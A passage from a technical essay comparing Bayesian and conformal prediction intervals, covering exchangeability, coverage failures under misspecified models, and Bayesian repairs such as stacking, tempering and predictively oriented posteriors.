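| Tails | 2/11, about 0.18 | 0.2 |

Both analysts predict heads. The Bayesian set contains only heads because heads alone has a probability above 80 per cent, and the conformal set excludes tails because its p-value of 0.2 does not exceed α. The Bayesian probability of tails is close to that p-value, but the p-values for heads and tails add up to 1.2, so they are not a probability distribution. The Bayesian can also use the same posterior to answer other questions. For example, the probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 15/22, or about 68 per cent.

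These extra answers depend on μ. A Bayesian who is fairly sure the coin is close to fair might use a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails. The probability of tails is then 51/109, about 47 per cent, so the 80 per cent set must include both results.

The conformal guarantee comes from counting the possible orders of the tosses. Suppose the ten tosses include two tails. Exchangeability makes all 45 possible orders equally probable, and a tail comes last in nine of them. The prediction set misses in those nine orders, or 20 per cent of the time. With a single tail it misses 10 per cent of the time, and if heads and tails each occur at least three times it never misses. The calculation does not depend on the coin's bias or on any eleventh toss.

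*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) uses de Finetti's theorem to argue that coherent prediction is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution, given an infinite exchangeable sequence and ordinary probability. This conclusion does not apply to conformal prediction, because it provides a set with a coverage guarantee and is not meant to supply a coherent degree of belief.

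Most machine learning assumes IID data, but Vovk finds that conformal prediction loses little by using only exchangeability. Any prediction method that is valid for IID data has a conformal counterpart with similar prediction sets, except on data that would be very unusual if they were IID. The ticket example with N = 7 is such an exception, because conformal prediction cannot exclude any outcome at an error rate below 1/7, or 14 per cent, whereas a method that relies on IID data can exclude the seventh ticket at 0.6 per cent.

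### Pupils in schools, and other weaker symmetries

Exam results from several schools are rarely exchangeable as a whole, because swapping a result from a strong school with one from a weak school changes the probability of the data. It may still be reasonable to treat results as exchangeable within each school. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability, which means that the joint probability stays the same under any reordering of results within schools.

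In the Bayesian approach, a version of de Finetti's theorem gives each school its own unknown distribution, and a joint prior connects these distributions. Results from one school can then improve predictions for another, as they do in hierarchical models. For conformal prediction, Fong and Holmes rank a new pupil's score only among pupils of the same school, and prove coverage of at least 1 − α for each school separately. This reduces the sample size, so a school with 12 past pupils has too few for a finite 95 per cent interval, which needs at least 19. Predicting the score of a pupil from an entirely new school is harder. The Bayesian model can still do so, but a conformal method needs a further assumption about how the schools relate to one another.

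Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors studied another weakening, weighted exchangeability, in which the joint probability becomes symmetric once we divide out a known weight function for each case. Vovk notes that this condition covers a known change in the mix of inputs, such as when a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients. Barber and her co-authors asked when weighted exchangeable sequences have a representation like de Finetti's. *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) adds an approximation for finite sequences, with an error bound that reduces to the Diaconis–Freedman bound when all the weights equal 1.

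### A judgement or a fact?

For de Finetti, exchangeability described a person's information. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with draws from an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. De Finetti's theorem describes the draws as if someone had first picked the contents at random from a prior, although nobody did. On this reading, two people can disagree about whether a sequence is exchangeable without either being wrong. For example, someone who saw a swindler switch coins after the fiftieth toss will not judge the tosses exchangeable, but someone who missed the switch may.

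Most writing on conformal prediction treats exchangeability as a fact about the process that produces the data, but it can also be an observer's judgment about the data. The rank argument is valid on both readings, but it supports a different conclusion on each. A coherent person who judges n + 1 cases exchangeable must, before seeing any of them, assign probability at least 1 − α to the set covering the new outcome. How often sets actually cover depends on the process, so switching the coin reduces coverage whether or not the observer knows about it.

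An experimenter can sometimes make the data exchangeable. Vovk points out that randomly permuting them is enough, even if the result is far from IID. A researcher who shuffles a file of old patients before splitting it into calibration and test cases can therefore rely on the guarantee for those test cases. A hospital can't shuffle next month's patients in with last year's, so exchangeability remains an assumption for the new patients.

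The two readings also have different consequences for testing. Data can count against exchangeability if it is a factual hypothesis, but no data can overturn it by Bayes' theorem if it is a judgement held with certainty, which is the difficulty Dawid found with calibration. To learn from evidence against exchangeability, a Bayesian must give some prior probability to an alternative, for example that today's weather depends on yesterday's, and the Bayesian's overall probabilities are then no longer exchangeable.

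### Testing by betting

A modern way to test exchangeability is to bet against it as cases arrive. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and may only place bets that are not expected to gain if the cases are exchangeable. If they are, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, so reaching 100 at any point is strong evidence against exchangeability.

In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) proved that a gambler who sees the raw results of coin tosses and bets on each in turn can never win under this rule. Each bet must be fair or worse for every possible bias, including biases so close to 1 that heads is almost certain, so it cannot pay a profit on heads. The same argument with biases near 0 rules out a profit on tails.

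Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by hiding the raw data from the gambler, who sees only each new case's conformal p-value among the cases so far, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the capital by a function of each p-value that averages 1 over this range. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the example of Vovk's function κu^(κ−1), where u is the p-value and κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If patients' stays begin to run far longer than the model predicts, small p-values accumulate and the capital grows.

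The gambler must also use only the p-values to decide when to stop. Ramdas and colleagues offer a test without this restriction. It averages the likelihood of the data over models in which each result depends on the previous one, then divides that average by the likelihood under a single coin with the best-fitting bias. They applied it to 4,404 days of rainfall records for North London, 59 per cent of them wet, and decisively rejected exchangeability. In a simulation with 5,000 tosses at a bias of 0.1 followed by 5,000 at 0.4, the equivalent p-value fell below 10⁻²⁰. They consider Vovk's approach particularly powerful for such abrupt changes.

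None of these tests can distinguish an endless exchangeable sequence from an IID one. By de Finetti's theorem, a single run of an exchangeable sequence looks like repeated tosses of one coin drawn from μ, and the run contains no tosses of the other coins that could have been drawn. Vovk adds that when exchangeability holds at every length, conformal prediction with random tie-breaking has the stronger guarantee that its errors at successive steps are independent, so the long-run share of errors tends to α.

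There are also departures from exchangeability that no test can detect. If the first coin has a different bias from all the later ones, a single toss of it provides too little information to reveal the difference. The same limitation matters more for prediction at the other end of the sequence, because the conformal guarantee requires the next case to be exchangeable with those already observed, and a test can use only the observed cases.

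## What a wrong model does to Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval can fail even when the cases are exchangeable, because it also relies on a likelihood and a prior. If the likelihood is wrong, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, usually around the parameter value that makes the model fit best. The predictive distribution then converges to a wrong distribution, and more data do not correct it.

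### The pseudo-true parameter

Let p₀ be the true density of the outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's density at a given θ is from p₀:

KL(θ) = ∫ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / f(y | θ)] dy

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the log of the ratio of the true density to the model's density, averaged over outcomes from the true distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The pseudo-true parameter θ* is the value of θ that minimizes this divergence. If the model is right, θ* is the true value.

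The posterior concentrates on θ* because likelihoods multiply across cases. The posterior odds of θ₁ against θ₂ are the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. The log of that ratio is a sum with one term per case, and by the law of large numbers the average term tends to KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁). The odds favouring the value with the smaller divergence therefore grow roughly exponentially with n.

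In the laboratory example with a true error variance of 4 instead of the assumed 1, let θ₀ be the true mean. The divergence is then (θ − θ₀)²/2 + 0.81, so θ* equals θ₀ and the analyst will eventually find the right mean. A value half a unit from θ₀ has a divergence 0.125 higher. After 1,000 readings, the log of the likelihood ratio between the two values is about 125 in favour of θ₀, with a standard deviation of 32. The constant 0.81 comes from the wrong variance and is the same for every θ, so it cancels from the odds. The posterior therefore narrows as fast as it would if the true variance were 1.

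Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of values that may contain more than one point. He also gave an example in which it never settles within that set. Suppose the model is N(θ, 1), with θ either −1 or 1, and the true distribution is N(0, 1). The two values of θ are equally far from the truth. With equal prior weights, the log of the posterior odds is twice the sum of the readings, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 2√n. After 100 readings, about 88 per cent of data sets give one value a posterior probability above 95 per cent, and later readings can shift the weight to the other. With nearly all the weight on θ = 1, the 90 per cent predictive interval runs from about −0.64 to 2.64 and contains only 74 per cent of new outcomes.

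Such ties are unusual in practice. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which the posterior collapses to a single value whether or not the model is right. It also shows that exponential models, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the theory to models in which the unknown is a whole curve or distribution. Their theorem requires enough prior probability near the closest distribution in the model and a limit on the model's complexity. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that the first condition alone is not sufficient.

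Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that an analyst who puts a suitable prior on a regression curve and assumes normal errors will recover the true curve in large samples, even if the errors are not normal. The predictions are then correct on average, but the intervals around them can still have the wrong width or shape.

### A formula for the limiting coverage

Once the posterior has concentrated on θ*, the predictive density p(y | D) is close to f(y | θ*). The credible predictive interval is therefore close to C*, the set that holds 1 − α of the probability under f(y | θ*). But new outcomes come from p₀, so

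limiting coverage = ∫ p₀(y) dy, taken over C*

The limiting coverage equals 1 − α only if the true distribution gives C* the same probability as the model does. If the cases have inputs, the formula gives the coverage at each input, and averaging over the inputs gives the marginal coverage. Pinsker's inequality implies that the limiting coverage differs from the nominal level by at most √(KL(θ*)/2). If the divergence at θ* is 0.005, for example, the limiting coverage is off by at most five percentage points.

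In the laboratory example, the coverage can be computed exactly for any number of readings. To keep the prior out of the calculation, suppose the analyst uses a flat one, which favours no value of θ. The posterior predictive distribution is then normal, centred on the average of the n readings, with variance 1 + 1/n. The 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 × √(1 + 1/n) on either side of the average. With a true standard deviation of 2, the difference between the next reading and the average has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 + 1/n). The square root cancels, which gives

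coverage = 2Φ(1.645 / 2) − 1 ≈ 0.59

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The nominal 90 per cent interval has a coverage of 59 per cent after one reading, after nine and after a million. Its half-width falls from 1.73 after nine readings towards 1.645, but it would have to approach 3.29 to cover 90 per cent of new readings. A split conformal interval around the same average takes its width from the actual residuals, so with a large calibration set its half-width does approach 3.29.

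Replacing the 2 in the formula with other true standard deviations gives the following results.

| True standard deviation of the errors | Coverage of the nominal 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9 per cent |
| 0.8 | 96 per cent |
| 1 (the model is right) | 90 per cent |
| 1.5 | 73 per cent |
| 2 | 59 per cent |
| 4 | 32 per cent |

### Intervals for a parameter and for an outcome

Most of the mathematical literature on wrong models concerns credible intervals for θ, not for new outcomes. With a correct model and a large sample, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that a 90 per cent credible interval for θ has about 90 per cent coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior is still approximately normal but its credible sets are no longer valid confidence sets.

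The reason is that the posterior variance differs from the variance of the posterior's centre across data sets. Let V be the average curvature of one case's negative log-likelihood at θ*, and let D be the variance of its slope there. For a single parameter, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), but the variance of the centre is D/(nV²). *Variational bagging* (2025) states the general version, in which the second quantity is called the sandwich covariance because D stands between two copies of the inverse of V. The two variances agree if D = V, which holds when the model is right. In the laboratory example V is 1 and D is 4, so the posterior variance is a quarter of the variance of the centre, and the 90 per cent credible interval for θ has a coverage of only 59 per cent.

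The two coverages agree here only because the wrong variance affects both in the same proportion. Suppose instead that the error variance is 1, as the model assumes, but a clerk enters every reading twice and the analyst treats the copies as separate readings. The posterior variance of θ is then half what it should be, and the 90 per cent credible interval covers θ about 76 per cent of the time in large samples. The predictive interval for a new reading still approaches 90 per cent coverage, because almost all of its width comes from the new reading's error, and the model has the variance of that error right. A proof that credible intervals for θ fail therefore does not show that predictive intervals fail.

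### Errors from the prior, the likelihood and the computation

A wrong prior usually does less lasting damage than a wrong likelihood. In the earlier example of a wrong prior, the analyst used N(0, 1) although the true θ was 10. The table compares the coverage of this analyst's 90 per cent interval with that of the flat-prior interval when the true standard deviation is 2.

| Readings | Wrong prior, correct likelihood | Flat prior, wrong likelihood |
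|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 9 | 75 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 99 | 90 per cent | 59 per cent |

After one reading, the wrong prior is far worse than the wrong likelihood, but 99 readings almost eliminate its effect because that prior does not rule out values near the truth. More data of the same kind never correct the wrong likelihood, so the analyst has to change the model or how they update it.

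Approximate computation can add errors even if both the prior and the likelihood are right. Random sampling leaves some noise in the ends of an interval. With 4,000 independent draws, the probability beyond an estimated 5 per cent limit is off by about 0.3 percentage points, and more draws reduce this error. Variational Bayes is a faster method that replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that in large samples this approximation is also centred on the pseudo-true parameter when the model is wrong. Its spread can still differ from the exact posterior's, and more data or computing time does not remove an error caused by the choice of family. An error in the spread has little effect on the interval for a single new outcome once n is large, because uncertainty about θ is then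 a small part of the interval. It matters more for models with very many parameters, such as neural networks.

### The 2001 comparison on ridge regression

Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001) compared Bayesian and conformal regions in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, where "typicalness" is their name for conformal prediction. Both methods used ridge regression, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs and pulls the weights towards zero. A ridge parameter a controls how strongly they are pulled. In the Bayesian version, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/a, and the noise variance is fixed at 1.

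The simulated data had five inputs, each drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, weights drawn from N(0, 1), and noise with variance 1, so the Bayesian model with a = 1 is exactly right. The experiment had ten runs, each with 100 training points and 100 test points, and used ridge parameters of 1, 1,000 and 10,000.

With a = 1, the Bayesian regions were valid. With a = 10,000, only about 15 per cent of the outcomes fell inside the nominal 90 per cent Bayesian regions, which were almost as narrow as with a = 1. The conformal regions contained almost exactly the stated share of outcomes at every level and for every a. *The typicalness framework* (2001), a longer version of the paper, adds that this was because they grew wider as a increased.

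A rough calculation explains the 15 per cent. Each input has a variance of about 33, so 100 training points contribute a precision of about 3,300 for each weight, while the prior contributes 10,000. The fitted weights are therefore about a quarter of the true ones. This makes the prediction errors roughly ten units, but the Bayesian region extends about 1.7 units on either side of the prediction. Normally distributed errors with a spread of ten units would fall inside that region about 14 per cent of the time.

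The failure comes from the prior, so it would fade with more data, though slowly. The same calculation gives coverage of about 40 per cent with 1,000 training points and 88 per cent with 10,000. With a = 10,000, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.01, so a true weight of 1 is 100 standard deviations from the prior's centre. Few analysts would keep such a prior after looking at the prediction errors. The longer version responds to the objection that its priors are unrealistic. It argues that common priors are often wrong on real data too, and that the resulting confidence values are then misleading even if the predictions are good.

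The tests on real data are fairer to the Bayesian method, because Melluish and colleagues chose a to give a reasonable mean squared error. The Bayesian regions were too narrow on data about cars' fuel consumption. On the Boston housing data they were valid at every level but much wider than the conformal regions, which were also valid. The fixed noise variance is probably the reason for both results, since it makes the regions too narrow when the real errors are larger than the model assumes and too wide when they are smaller.

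The conformal method had an advantage in all of these tests because Melluish and colleagues drew the training and test points at random from the same source, which makes them exchangeable. The tests therefore show what happens when the Bayesian assumptions fail and the conformal assumption holds, but not the reverse.

### Wrong models that make intervals too wide

A wrong model doesn't always make a Bayesian analysis overconfident, as both the housing result and the theory show. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) concludes that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. With a single parameter, they are too narrow in large samples if D is greater than V and too wide if D is less than V. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that the coverage of credible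 sets could be arbitrarily far from the advertised level.

The same wrong model can even produce intervals that are too wide at one nominal level and too narrow at another. Suppose the waiting times between hospital admissions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and an analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The closest normal distribution has the true mean and variance, both equal to 1. Its 80 per cent interval contains 90 per cent of waiting times, and its 95 per cent interval is almost exactly right. But its 99 per cent interval contains only 97 per cent, so it misses nearly three times as often as it should. All the misses are long waits, because all three intervals start below zero.

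Hasan, Murshed and Hasan (2026), in *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model*, found both kinds of error in simulated counts. The negative binomial distribution describes counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Its variance is μ + μ²/θ, where μ is the mean, so a small θ means a large spread. Hasan and colleagues fitted this model to data from other distributions, using 1,000 data sets for each setting, and computed nominal 95 per cent predictive intervals.

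Some of the study's maximum-likelihood results are doubtful. When the model is correct, with μ = 5 and θ = 1, the coverage of the maximum-likelihood interval for the mean falls from 77 to 57 per cent as the sample grows from 20 to 200. It should rise towards 95 per cent, so the study probably made an error in estimating θ by maximum likelihood. The Bayesian intervals in the same settings have coverage of 95 or 96 per cent, as expected, so the results below, all for μ = 10, use only the Bayesian intervals. The Poisson–lognormal data have the same mean and variance as the negative binomial distribution but a different shape. For the data with extra zeros, the study sets 20 per cent of the counts to zero and makes the rest larger to keep the mean at 10.

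| Sample | Quantity predicted | Model correct | Poisson–lognormal data | Data with extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 counts, θ = 0.1 | One new count | 94 per cent | 95 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 20 counts, θ = 0.1 | Mean of 30 new counts | 92 per cent | 79 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 200 counts, θ = 10 | One new count | 96 per cent | 96 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 200 counts, θ = 10 | Mean of 30 new counts | 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 99 per cent |

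The lowest coverage in the table, 79 per cent, was also the lowest for any Bayesian predictive interval in the study. The Poisson–lognormal distribution gets much of its variance from rare, very large counts, which a sample of 20 often lacks. A single new count is rarely that large, so its interval still works. The mean of 30 new counts is more likely to include a very large one, and averaging makes the interval narrower, so errors in the estimated mean matter more. On average, the interval for the mean was less than half as wide as when the model was correct.

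With 200 counts and extra zeros, the interval for one new count contained the outcome in all 1,000 runs. A negative binomial distribution with a mean of 10 can produce many zeros only if its spread is large, and a larger spread also makes very high counts more likely. Fitting the zeros therefore exaggerated the upper tail, and the average interval was about 36 counts wide, compared with 17 when the model was correct.

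## Bayesian repairs for a wrong model

Bayesian statisticians rarely believe their models are exactly right. Their usual response to the failures above is to test the model and replace it if it fails. If they have no adequate replacement, they can average several models or change how the posterior uses the data. Most of these repairs have guarantees only for large samples or for the parameter θ, which are weaker than a guarantee of coverage for the next outcome.

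### Checking and enlarging the model

Little's test of the sample variance was a posterior predictive check, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model and compares a summary of each with the same summary of the observed data. If few simulated summaries are as extreme as the observed one, the model does not reproduce that feature of the data.

In the laboratory example, the model fixes the standard deviation of the errors at 1 when it is really 2. An analyst who rejects the model when the sample variance of nine readings exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated variances will reject it in 87 per cent of data sets. With a flat prior, checking the average instead would never reveal a problem, because the simulated averages always centre on the observed average.

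After rejecting the model, the analyst can enlarge it by treating the error variance as a second unknown parameter. With the standard noninformative prior, the 90 per cent predictive interval from nine readings is their average ± 1.86 × s × √(1 + 1/9), where s is the sample standard deviation. If the errors are normal, the interval's coverage is exactly 90 per cent for every true mean and variance.

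If the analyst enlarges the model only when the check rejects it, overall coverage is 88 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without the check. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the check rejects the model in only 55 per cent of data sets, and overall coverage is 85 per cent. Coverage is lower for this milder error because the check detects it less often. Starting with the larger model would give 90 per cent coverage in both cases.

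A nonparametric model goes further and treats the whole distribution of outcomes as unknown. Under the Dirichlet process prior, the predictive probability of a set C is

P(y ∈ C | D) = [c G(C) + n Fₙ(C)] / (c + n)

where G is the analyst's initial guess at the distribution, Fₙ(C) is the share of past outcomes in C, and c is the number of observations the guess is worth. With c = 10 and 990 past outcomes, the guess has only 1 per cent of the weight. Coverage tends to the nominal level for any continuous distribution of independent outcomes. But after ten outcomes the guess still has half the weight. If the cases have continuous inputs, the model also needs assumptions about how outcomes at one input relate to those at another, and these can be wrong too.

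### A limit to widening the prior

Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proved that when an analyst cannot choose between many predictors, putting a prior over all of them and updating it on the data can fail for every possible prior. His predictors give probabilities for the next symbol in an endless sequence. The loss at each step, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability given to the symbol that occurs. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best predictor in the set.

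Sequences can contain the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Each sequence of 0s and 1s in which the long-run frequency of 1s is one-third has its own predictor. While the data match that sequence, the predictor gives probability 1/3 to a 1 and 2/3 to a 0. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever. Each predictor's average log loss on its own sequence is 0.92 bits per symbol.

A Bayesian mixture must spread its prior over all these sequences. After T symbols, the prior weight on sequences that still match the data is typically about 2^(−0.92T). The matching predictors also give the data a probability of about 2^(−0.92T), and the mixture's probability is the product of the two. The mixture therefore loses about 1.84 bits per symbol on some sequences, more than the 1.58 bits lost by guessing evenly among three symbols. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/3 to a one loses only 0.92 bits per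 symbol, but it is not in the set, and no mixture of the set's members reproduces it.

Such a set must be uncountable. With a countable list, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with prior weight 1/1,000 by at most 10 bits. The failure also requires a wrong model. If a member of the set generates the data, then by the main result of *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018), some prior keeps the excess loss from growing faster than logarithmically. Ryabko's theorem concerns logarithmic loss and does not imply poor coverage, and non-Bayesian ways of combining the same predictors also fail in his example. The theorem does show that an analyst may need a predictor from outside the set, whatever prior they choose.

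### Stacking and Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictive distribution by the posterior probability that the model is true. If none of the models is true, nearly all the weight usually ends up on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have predicted the past cases best. It maximises

Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | D₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

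where D₋ᵢ is the data without case i, Mₖ is the kth model, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* compares model averaging with stacking on data from N(3.4, 1), using eight candidate models, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). In large samples, model averaging selects N(3, 1), whose 90 per cent interval contains 87 per cent of new outcomes. Stacking puts a weight of about 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1). This reduces the divergence between the true and predictive distributions from 0.08 to about 0.01, but the combined distribution is wider than the true one, so its 90 per cent interval contains 93 per cent of outcomes. Stacking is asymptotically optimal for the chosen score among weighted averages of the models, but this does not guarantee correct coverage.

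Stacking is also less sensitive than model averaging to arbitrary choices. Adding a second copy of N(4, 1) to the list doubles that model's prior weight in model averaging but does not affect the stacked prediction. Widening an already flat prior inside one model from a scale of 10 to 100 divides that model's posterior probability by about ten, although its predictions barely change.

Stacking works poorly with small samples because it uses past cases to represent future ones. In the simulations, the leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five cases per parameter. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends stacking when no model is true and none clearly predicts best. It also warns that past data can be a bad guide, as with rare diseases. A sample of hundreds of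 healthy people and no patients gives little information about how rare the disease is, so the estimate must depend on prior information.

### Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

π_η(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) × [f(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × f(yₙ | xₙ, θ)]^η

If the likelihood is raised to a power η, the result is the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. When η = ½, each case counts half as much as it does in the ordinary posterior. A generalised posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with another measure of loss, such as squared error.

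Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a regression in which tempering helps a great deal. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The analyst averages over models with between 0 and 50 inputs, all of which assume constant noise. In reality, each case has a 50% chance of being "easy", meaning that the outcome and all the inputs are exactly zero, and only the other cases are noisy. The best available model has the right four inputs, but ordinary Bayes gives more posterior weight to models with far more. Its predictions have large squared errors, and it underestimates those errors. These problems disappear only in very large samples, and the samples must be larger still with 100 possible inputs.

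The posterior averages many complicated regressions with small noise variances. These regressions agree only at the easy points, so the averaged prediction is narrow there and wide elsewhere. The averaged prediction therefore fits the uneven noise better than any single regression with constant noise can. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that ordinary Bayes is fine for logarithmic loss for this reason, but it fails at estimating the average outcome for given inputs because the complicated regressions have fitted noise.

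Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. For each trial value of η, it goes through the cases in order and computes the tempered posterior from the earlier cases. It then records the log loss of f(y | x, θ) on the next case, averaged over draws of θ from that posterior. SafeBayes chooses the η with the smallest total loss. Averaging the losses of single draws penalises a posterior whose models disagree. Scoring the models' averaged prediction instead would choose an η close to 1 and leave the problem in place. In a polynomial version of the example with 100 cases, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many cases as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the cases carry almost no information.

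The supporting theorem shows that a time-averaged version of the posterior concentrates on the best model in the set if the ratio of any two models' densities is bounded. Normal regression models do not satisfy this condition, so the evidence for regression is experimental. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and do not establish how often real data behave this way.

### Correct uncertainty about θ, wrong intervals for y

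Sandwich corrections change the spread of the posterior so that it matches how much the estimate of θ varies between data sets. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) does this by replacing the likelihood with the approximate sampling distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the sandwich variance. The method is robust to a wrong model in large samples. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, propose another replacement posterior and claim that its uncertainty estimates are also valid in small samples.

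In the laboratory example with a flat prior, the ordinary posterior variance of θ is 1/n and the sandwich variance is 4/n. Tempering with η = ¼ gives the same posterior as the sandwich correction. Its 90 per cent credible interval for θ has the right coverage, but the predictive distribution still adds a new error with variance 1, so the predictive variance is 1 + 4/n when it should be 4 + 4/n.

| Readings | Corrected interval for θ | Ordinary predictive interval | Corrected predictive interval |
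|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 9 | 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 99 | 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 60 per cent |

The benefit for prediction fades as readings accumulate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result for tempering in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. For all powers within a fixed range, the predictive distributions approach the same limit, the model's density at its best-fitting θ. If that density is miscalibrated, the tempered predictions will be too.

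An alternative due to Wu and Martin also tempers the likelihood inside the predictive distribution. In the laboratory example, raising the N(θ, 1) density to the power ¼ and rescaling it produces N(θ, 4), which gives 90 per cent coverage for any number of readings. A single power can correct the error here because only the spread is wrong, but it could not turn a symmetric distribution into a skewed one.

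The limit also changes if the power shrinks as data accumulate. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulates a regression that omits an important input. SafeBayes settled near a constant power, but choosing the power by cross-validated predictive density made it shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. The laboratory example suggests why. With a flat prior and η = 1/(3n), the posterior for θ never narrows. Its variance stays at 3, which makes up for the missing error variance, so predictive coverage is 88 per cent after nine readings and tends to 90 per cent. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior has its usual normal limit only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

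### Posteriors designed for prediction

Predictively oriented posteriors keep this extra spread on purpose. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over θ that minimises

−Σᵢ ∫ log f(yᵢ | θ) Q(dθ) + KL(Q ‖ π)

where the last term penalises distance from the prior. With logarithmic loss, the new posterior minimises

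−(λ/n) Σᵢ log ∫ f(yᵢ | θ) Q(dθ) + KL(Q ‖ π)

where λ sets the weight of the data. The main change is the order of the logarithm and the average. The ordinary posterior scores each θ separately, so in large samples it does best by concentrating on the single best value. The new one scores the averaged prediction and stays spread out if a mixture predicts better. SafeBayes makes the opposite change because its goal is a good single regression.

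In the laboratory example, averaging N(θ, 1) over values of θ with variance 3 gives the true error variance of 4, so the new posterior's predictions become correct in large samples. But if the true standard deviation is 0.5, averaging can only widen predictions that are already too wide. The posterior then concentrates on one value of θ, as in ordinary Bayes, and the 90 per cent interval still contains 99.9 per cent of outcomes.

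McLatchie and colleagues prove that expected coverage tends to the nominal level if some mixture of the model's distributions equals the true distribution. Otherwise the predictions are generally not calibrated, although the remaining error may be small. They tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, whose redshifts have a long upper tail. The ordinary Bayesian intervals covered too few of the redshifts at nominal levels above 90 per cent, and the new intervals had much better coverage.

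The method takes a lot of computation because it simulates many interacting values of θ at once, and simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation whose density can be computed at any single θ, so standard sampling methods can be used. The paper applies these methods to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology.

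### From large samples to the next case

An analyst cannot work out from a theorem about the limit how many cases are enough, because the number depends on the unknown true distribution. Suppose one reading in ten from the laboratory's instrument is a gross error, far larger than any normal reading. The probability that nine good readings are followed by a gross error is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9 per cent. If gross errors are large enough, any method that always reports a finite interval will miss the tenth reading in these cases, so its nominal 99 per cent interval will fail at least 3.9 per cent of the time. This applies to the enlarged normal model, stacking and predictively oriented posteriors, even if some of them could estimate the frequency of gross errors from thousands of readings.

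A finite-sample guarantee has to hold for this instrument too. With nine calibration readings, the split conformal set at the 99 per cent level is the whole line, which is valid but useless. A Bayesian with good reason to rule out gross errors can report a finite interval, but the stated 99 per cent is only as reliable as that reason. The conformal interval becomes finite at 99 calibration readings, and its marginal coverage is at least 99 per cent with or without gross errors, provided the next reading is exchangeable with the others.

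## What an average guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee is an average over data sets and new cases. A 90 per cent guarantee allows any pattern of errors that averages 10 per cent overall. The errors may all fall on one kind of patient, or an unlucky calibration set may produce an error rate far above 10 per cent. The pattern depends largely on the model and the score, so their quality still matters when using conformal prediction.

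### Four kinds of coverage

Let C(x) be the prediction set for a new case with input x and outcome y, built from the data D. Four different probabilities describe how often the set contains y:

marginal coverage = P(y ∈ C(x))

training-conditional coverage = P(y ∈ C(x) | D)

group-conditional coverage = P(y ∈ C(x) | x ∈ G)

input-conditional coverage = P(y ∈ C(x) | x = x₀)

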